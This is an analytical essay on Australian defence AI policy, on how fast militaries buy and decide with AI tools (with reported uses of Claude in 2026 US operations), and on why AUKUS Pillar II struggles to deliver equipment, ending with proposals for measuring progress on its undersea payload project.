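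The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the policy already asks too much. It appeared in May, before Turillazzi's June article. The author's company works on electronic warfare (EW) jammers that learn in the field how to respond to unfamiliar signals. The author argues that nobody can trace how such a system turns inputs into outputs, and that officials who are personally accountable will refuse to field what they can't predict. The author proposes judging officials on how well they tested and supervised the system.

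The worry about cautious officials is reasonable. The claim that traceability is impossible holds only if traceability means explaining every calculation inside a neural network. Under a looser definition, engineers can make a jammer traceable by having it record what it detected, which version of its software was running and what it did. The author's complaint that a jammer faces the same rules as an autonomous weapon that kills is only partly right, because the principles apply to all AI but the controls vary with the risk. Defence could settle much of this by publishing what counts as traceable for each kind of system.

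### Buying quickly and deciding quickly

Davis calls Defence's focus on trusted autonomy and international law "unavoidable". He adds that this focus, together with technical caution, slows the ADF's large-scale acquisition of autonomous systems, and he wants faster acquisition that still meets the obligations. He doesn't cite a purchase that a legal review delayed, so it is hard to know how much of the delay is due to law.

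Turillazzi is mostly concerned with the speed of decisions, and she wants to slow down a small number of them. She also wants Defence to buy software faster, because late deliveries tempt commanders to rush systems into use and to rely on prototypes. These aims are compatible, because the navy could take only a month to buy a program that makes an officer wait twenty minutes before raising an alert.

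One of Turillazzi's less noticed proposals would bar higher-risk AI from operations until the data it uses meets the standards of OneDefence, a program to bring together Defence's scattered data systems. Patchy data produces unreliable advice, but large data programs often run late, and this rule could delay good software for years. Davis goes further than she would on the speed of decisions. He imagines a conflict in 2035 in which a "silicon commander" advises human decision-makers while managing operations at machine speed. He keeps humans "on the loop", but doesn't discuss which decisions should wait for them.

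Two American operations in 2026 offer evidence on both kinds of speed. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. *The 90-Second War*, an earlier essay on The Cove, cites press reports that those forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, on classified networks. Claude's exact role is secret. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Claude was reportedly running inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes.

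A military can buy a commercial model and quickly use it in war if it has already built the system around it. The Pentagon had been working on Maven for nearly a decade, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London. The Pentagon fielded Anthropic's model, Claude, even though the company barred its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic later refused to drop those limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, one day before the attack on Iran. Claude stayed in use because officials expected removing it to take three to twelve months, as The Cove recounts.

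The evidence on decisions is less clear. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. *The 90-Second War* calculates that 900 strikes in 12 hours left less than 48 seconds to review each one. That would be true only if a single team reviewed them one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 40 minutes for each target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. A note to the essay also acknowledges that the 90 seconds in its title is a projection by analysts. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026)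 finds it unclear how much US forces relied on AI, and RUSI's commentators could not establish how closely people supervised it.

A US attack on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians. The Cove's essay calls the strike AI-directed. RUSI's commentators think that AI tools almost certainly played some part, but attribute the strike to apparently faulty historical data that people had failed to check. If they are right, a rule requiring someone to confirm the age and source of the data might have prevented it, while faster software would only have led to the same mistake sooner. Neither operation tests Turillazzi's main fear, however, because the United States had chosen to attack both times and neither opponent had nuclear weapons.

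Australia may also find it hard to set its own pace. *The 90-Second War* warns that an ADF with slower staff processes would hold up American operations. The later essay on The Cove replies that an Australian commander answers to Australian law even when the recommendation comes from a partner's software. Because Australia has not published its own standard for such decisions, its officers in practice follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool. An Australian threshold would work in a coalition only if the partners built it into their shared software or Australian officers applied it by hand while their allies waited.

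## How to make AUKUS Pillar II deliver equipment

Some of the urgency about AUKUS Pillar II comes from ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which found in 2023 that China led the world in 19 of 23 technologies relevant to AUKUS. The tracker compares countries' shares of the most highly cited papers in each field. It doesn't count weapons in service and can't count secret research, so a country may lead in papers on underwater robots without having an effective one in service. An August 2024 update put China ahead in 57 of 64 technologies, but that list includes fields with little connection to AUKUS, so it doesn't show whether China now leads in more than 19 of the original 23.

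Pillar II's main problem is getting technology from a working prototype into use by a military unit, and more research would not fix that. ASPI's papers differ on the cause, citing export rules, hidden budgets, too many priorities, and a failure to agree on which military problem the technology should solve.

### Export rules

In *AUKUS Pillar 2 critical pathways*, Henneke and Stephens (2024) looked for the cause in regulation. They gathered evidence from more than 170 organisations through surveys, interviews and workshops. Most complaints concerned the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on who may receive US military technology.

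The delays accumulate because one approval rarely covers everyone on a project. An ITAR exemption could save up to nine months when the US Government transferred technology to the Australian Government. But the Australian Government usually works with contractors, and each contractor needed a separate agreement, which took four weeks to six months. When a contractor replaced an employee, the replacement might wait months for clearance to see the data. SYPAQ, an Australian company whose cardboard drone can cost as little as A$5,000, commonly waited eight to fifteen weeks for approval to export a military order.

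American officials have long marked new defence data as closed to foreigners by default, and Australian companies described joint projects that collapsed when a key component turned out to carry that label. Henneke and Stephens trace this default to incentives, because officials face a much harsher penalty for classifying too little than for classifying too much. A new law telling them to share more may therefore change little.

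Raytheon Australia and Leidos, two defence contractors that stand to gain from freer trade, paid for part of the study. Their influence is hard to see in the findings, which include an accusation that American prime contractors use export licences to keep data from Australian bidders and a warning that complicated rules favour big firms. The method is a bigger limitation, because companies asked what holds them back are likely to name a regulator before a weak product, although the study also included interviews with officials.

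The governments have since met the most prominent demand. Since September 2024, most defence goods, technology and services have been able to move among the three countries without individual export licences, subject to conditions, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. Progress on the other demands is uneven.

| What Henneke and Stephens wanted | What has happened |
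|---|---|
| Simpler export rules that match across the three countries | Largely done for trade among the partners |
| Lighter Australian rules for dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses | The United States relaxed its own rules in April 2024, before the study appeared |
| Compatible technical standards | Promised for uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) |
| Security rules and clearances that work across borders | Industry was still asking for this in 2025 |
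| A narrow test case for each of the six technology areas, run by a jointly staffed and funded office | One signature project, with no joint office announced |

The reform also had a drawback that Henneke and Stephens had predicted. Australia tightened its own controls to match American ones, and new criminal offences took effect in March 2025. Small firms with many foreign employees, or with customers outside AUKUS, must now spend more on compliance, and they will struggle to win contracts in the American market that the reform opened to them.

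Licences can't have been the only obstacle. The partners took almost 21 months after the exemption began to name their first joint project.

### Budgets that companies can see

Jason Van der Schyff and Courtney Stewart of ASPI blame the way governments pay for Pillar II. In *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast* (The Strategist, August 2025), they argue that companies can't judge when to invest because Australia's Pillar II money is buried in other budget lines. They draw on *Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2*, a report from the Australian employers' association Ai Group. Even when the three countries set companies a joint challenge, each government evaluates and funds its own entrants, so one project runs on three timetables.

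They want two Pillar II funding lines in the Integrated Investment Program. One would pay for equipment that forces could use soon, and the other for stronger supply chains. Each equipment package would have a named leader, a trial every quarter and a date for first use. Defence would release the money in stages as each package met its milestones, and move it elsewhere if the package missed them. It would also publish a quarterly scorecard of spending and progress.

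Recent announcements support the complaint about visibility. Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026) reported that Defence awarded A$6.2 million to three companies in an AUKUS maritime challenge in July 2026. Three months later, Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) cited up to A$5.8 billion over the decade for uncrewed undersea warfare. The first figure is about a tenth of 1% of the second, and a company can't tell how much of the difference is open to Pillar II projects. A separate budget line would help, though Defence would have to decide what belongs in it. The A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark program is an Australian purchase, but the vehicles will carry payloads developed with the allies, so officials could count all, some or none of the money.

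Paying in stages is riskier because a firm can lose money over a delay it didn't cause. If an Australian firm must fit an American sonar to a vehicle by June to receive its next A$4 million, and the sonar arrives in September, it misses that payment. Small firms would suffer most. Henneke and Stephens heard that a three-week delay to an export approval can mean a missed mortgage payment on the owner's house. The rule would be fairer if it excused delays that a partner government caused. Even then, an Australian budget line couldn't bind the American or British government.

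ASPI also has an interest here, since the article ends with an invitation for companies to join the institute's own Pillar II network. That is a reason to examine the proposal for a supply-chain fund closely, though it doesn't weaken the case for publishing budgets.

### Fewer technologies

Malcolm Davis sees the number of priorities as Pillar II's main problem, and his case for large uncrewed fleets includes narrowing it. In The Strategist in August 2025, he took up a proposal by Abraham Denmark, who helped to set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel. *The AUKUS Inflection*, which they had just published through the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called Pillar II's technology areas "too broad and unfocused" and proposed concentrating on autonomy, long-range strike, and integrated air and missile defence.

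Air and missile defence isn't among Pillar II's six areas, so this plan would drop some subjects and add a large new one. Davis accepts that and wants the pact expanded. His reasons mostly concern Australia, whose government had put off buying missile interceptors until after its 2026 plan, even though proven ones were on sale. He also doesn't think the United States should have to defend Australia's northern bases. But Australia could simply buy the proven interceptors. The stronger argument for a joint program is that none of the partners can buy enough ready-made defences against hypersonic weapons, and counter-hypersonics is already a Pillar II area.

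Davis also sees a risk that Japan and South Korea might feel shut out if the three partners settled on a short list without them. Japan has worked with Australia and the United States on missile defence and has taken part in Pillar II exercises with autonomous systems. South Korea could contribute long-range strike weapons and missile defence. Australia can still work with Japan outside Pillar II, though a separate arrangement means agreeing on technical standards twice. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) describes Australian, Japanese and American forces connecting their uncrewed vessels during an exercise in Japan.

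### A problem before a technology

Bryce Barros thinks the AUKUS partners have been making their choices in the wrong order. In the brief ASPI published on 3 December 2026, he proposes that they start with a shared military problem and agree on what a solution must achieve. They would then check whether they could achieve it with equipment they already own or have ordered, different tactics, or systems that work together better. They would turn to experiments and new technology only to fill any remaining gap.

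His five recommendations would carry this out through existing AUKUS and national institutions instead of a new body. The central one is a common framework for decisions, based on scenarios the three countries write together, according to Newsroom America's *ASPI Report Calls for Common Decision Framework to Improve AUKUS Pillar 2* (2026). If each military wrote its own scenarios, it would describe the war it already plans for. Britain might put the North Atlantic first and Australia the seas to its north, so they would ask for different equipment.

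Eighteen months before the remedy appeared, the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem" (Dean and Nason 2025). The Sydney-based centre has also published Sophie Mayo's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II*, a list of projects organised around three problems: matching China's numbers, keeping command networks working under attack, and supplying forces efficiently. Mayo prefers mature technology. One of her options is an AUKUS version of Replicator, an American program meant to deliver thousands of uncrewed systems, according to the centre's *AI and autonomy should take pole position for AUKUS Pillar II*.

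Mayo's list falls between Davis's approach and Barros's. Like Barros, she begins with problems, but she has already decided that AI and autonomy will solve them. Under Barros's method, the best answer to a supply problem might be a second fuel depot. Unlike Davis, Mayo doesn't want the partners to abandon the other technology areas.

Barros's and Davis's proposals are the hardest to reconcile, because Davis chooses three technologies before the partners have agreed on the scenario Barros wants them to start from. That scenario might need quantum navigation, which Davis would have dropped. Barros's approach could also be too slow for the companies Henneke and Stephens interviewed, which wanted joint projects to begin at once and expose problems along the way. Three defence ministries could spend a year arguing over scenarios. Limiting the first scenario to one task in one place would reduce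 that risk.

The budget proposals complement Barros's. A date for first use means little without an agreed requirement for what the equipment must do and the money to meet it. With all three in place, export reform would be more specific, because officials would know which data had to cross which border and by when.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about all of these explanations. Euan Graham, a defence analyst, writes in the Australian Naval Institute's *What next for AUKUS Pillar II* that commentators use Pillar II as a "sounding board for their pet projects" because so little about it is public.

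### The signature project

The first signature project, announced in May 2026, is a partial test of whether Pillar II can deliver equipment. It covers the payloads that uncrewed underwater vehicles carry, such as sensors and weapons, and the systems that let the vehicles share information and work together, but not the vehicles themselves. Delivery is to start in 2027.

The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the first phase, each country develops its own payloads, specialising in a different kind of effect, and designs them to fit all three countries' vehicles. In the second, the partners develop and produce payloads together. An Australian official quoted by the Australian Department of Defence (2026) said the project would deliver "capability that none of us could achieve alone". That describes the second phase better than the first,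 in which the countries mainly share the connection between payload and vehicle.

Britain has been the most specific about its share. It is leading work on three payloads, which all three fleets should be able to use from 2027, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026):

- a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many points along the vehicle's path into one sharp image of the seabed
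- a deployable sensor for finding submarines
- a "non-kinetic effector", a device that acts on a target by some means other than physical impact.

Australia's ministers announced in October that engineers were fitting payloads such as supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones to the Ghost Shark, Speartooth and Bluebottle. Neither government's announcement describes an American payload.

The best public evidence that equipment can move between fleets is only a single launch of an unarmed torpedo in Scotland. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) reports that on 13 September 2026 Excalibur, the Royal Navy's experimental UUV, launched an exercise version of the Mk 48, a torpedo that the United States and Australia developed together. The two navies involved wanted to prove the connection between weapon and vehicle, which the first phase depends on.

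The October trials off San Diego, called Maritime Big Play Pacific, were larger. For a week the partners practised hunting submarines, attacking targets, resupplying forces under threat and operating on the seabed. Britain contributed 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes software that two British companies showed there for coping with poor underwater communications. One program predicts how well communications will work in local conditions. The other lets a group of UUVs divide tasks among themselves with less direction from headquarters. The ministers and Naval Today list what took part but not how well anything performed, so the trials are evidence of activity, which Barros warns against mistaking for delivery.

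Australia's ministers say the partners had already tested payloads at the same series of exercises over the previous three years. The first deliveries probably come from national work that began well before the announcement, so the 2027 date is less impressive than it looks.

### The project in Barros's order

Set against Barros's steps, the public record is thinnest at the beginning.

| Step | What is public | What is not public |
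|---|---|---|
| Agree on a shared problem | A list of missions, including seabed protection, surveillance, strike, logistics, mine countermeasures and electronic warfare | Which mission comes first, where, and against whom |
| Set requirements | Payloads must be interchangeable | How far, how fast or how reliably they must work |
| Check existing equipment, tactics and interoperability | The project reuses each country's vehicles and promises common control systems | Whether anyone compared new payloads with cheaper options |
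| Experiment on the remaining gap | The Scottish launch and the San Diego trials | Results, and the standard for success |
| Buy and field | Delivery starts in 2027 | Numbers, cost and the units that will receive them |

The partners may have done some of this in secret. But a list that covers most of what a navy does underwater is too broad to serve as the shared problem, because almost any payload would fit it.

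A narrower problem shows what the missing steps would add. Suppose a suspicious ship passes over 300 kilometres of seabed cable north-west of Australia, and the partners agree they must be able to search the whole route for explosives within six hours. A UUV surveying at 4 knots covers about 44 kilometres in that time, so the partners would need seven of them, fitted with the new sonar and already spread along the cable.

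Before buying seven vehicles, the partners check what data they already have. Australian radar, an American patrol aircraft and a British satellite company each hold part of the ship's track. Combined, the tracks show that the ship slowed down along only 100 kilometres of the route, which three vehicles can search. With an agreement to share data, the partners therefore need four fewer vehicles. To pass the trial, the three vehicles must find dummy explosives along 100 kilometres within six hours. The same calculation would begin to answer how many uncrewed vehicles Australia needs, a question Davis leaves open.

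The example depends on the partners sharing what they see. Groffman, in *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will*, argues that access to the data is a harder question than the drones. Australia's neighbours have cables and coastlines in the same waters, so the partners would have to decide what to tell them. Groffman is general counsel of a defence exporter but has no obvious commercial reason to raise this point. More surveillance also brings the escalation risk that Gerald Mako described for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The partners could consider that risk when they write the scenario instead of after delivery.

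### Measuring delivery

Barros would judge Pillar II by how well equipment meets the agreed requirements and how long it takes to go from agreeing on a need to first fielding something that meets it. He would not rely on the number of projects or demonstrations alone.

The second measure is simple, but its result depends on the start date. If the partners agreed on the need when they announced the signature project, a first delivery in 2027 would come 7 to 19 months later, which is fast for defence. If they recognised it when they created AUKUS in September 2021, the wait would be five to a little over six years. Governments will prefer the later start date, so the measure works only if they publish the date they agree on each need.

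It also gives a result only once, at the end. The quarterly scorecard that Van der Schyff and Stewart want would reveal delays while ministers could still act on them. But spending and trials are the easiest kinds of progress to report, and a project could meet every milestone and still produce equipment that nobody needs. The two measures work better together, with milestones taken from the agreed requirement.

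John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen propose a much broader test in ASPI's *Undersea power* (October 2026). They ask whether Australia will be better able to shape its surroundings than it would have been without AUKUS, and want a published capability report so that Parliament can judge this long before the first submarine arrives. The report would have to cover people, industry and infrastructure as well as equipment, so it would reveal failures the other measures miss, such as a new sonar with no trained analysts to read its images. But nobody can observe how Australia would have fared without AUKUS, and a government assessing its own policy would be tempted to assume the country would have been weak. A report would be more useful to Parliament if it compared what Australia can do underwater now with what it could do a year earlier.

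Some of the most useful figures would have to stay secret, because an adversary who knew how far away a sonar can detect a submarine would know how far away to stay. Dates, costs and quantities are less sensitive, and quantities matter most to Davis's argument. One sonar on one Ghost Shark would count as delivery on Barros's clock, even though the cable search needs three vehicles. The requirement therefore has to specify how much seabed the force must cover, or the partners could report fast delivery of too little equipment.
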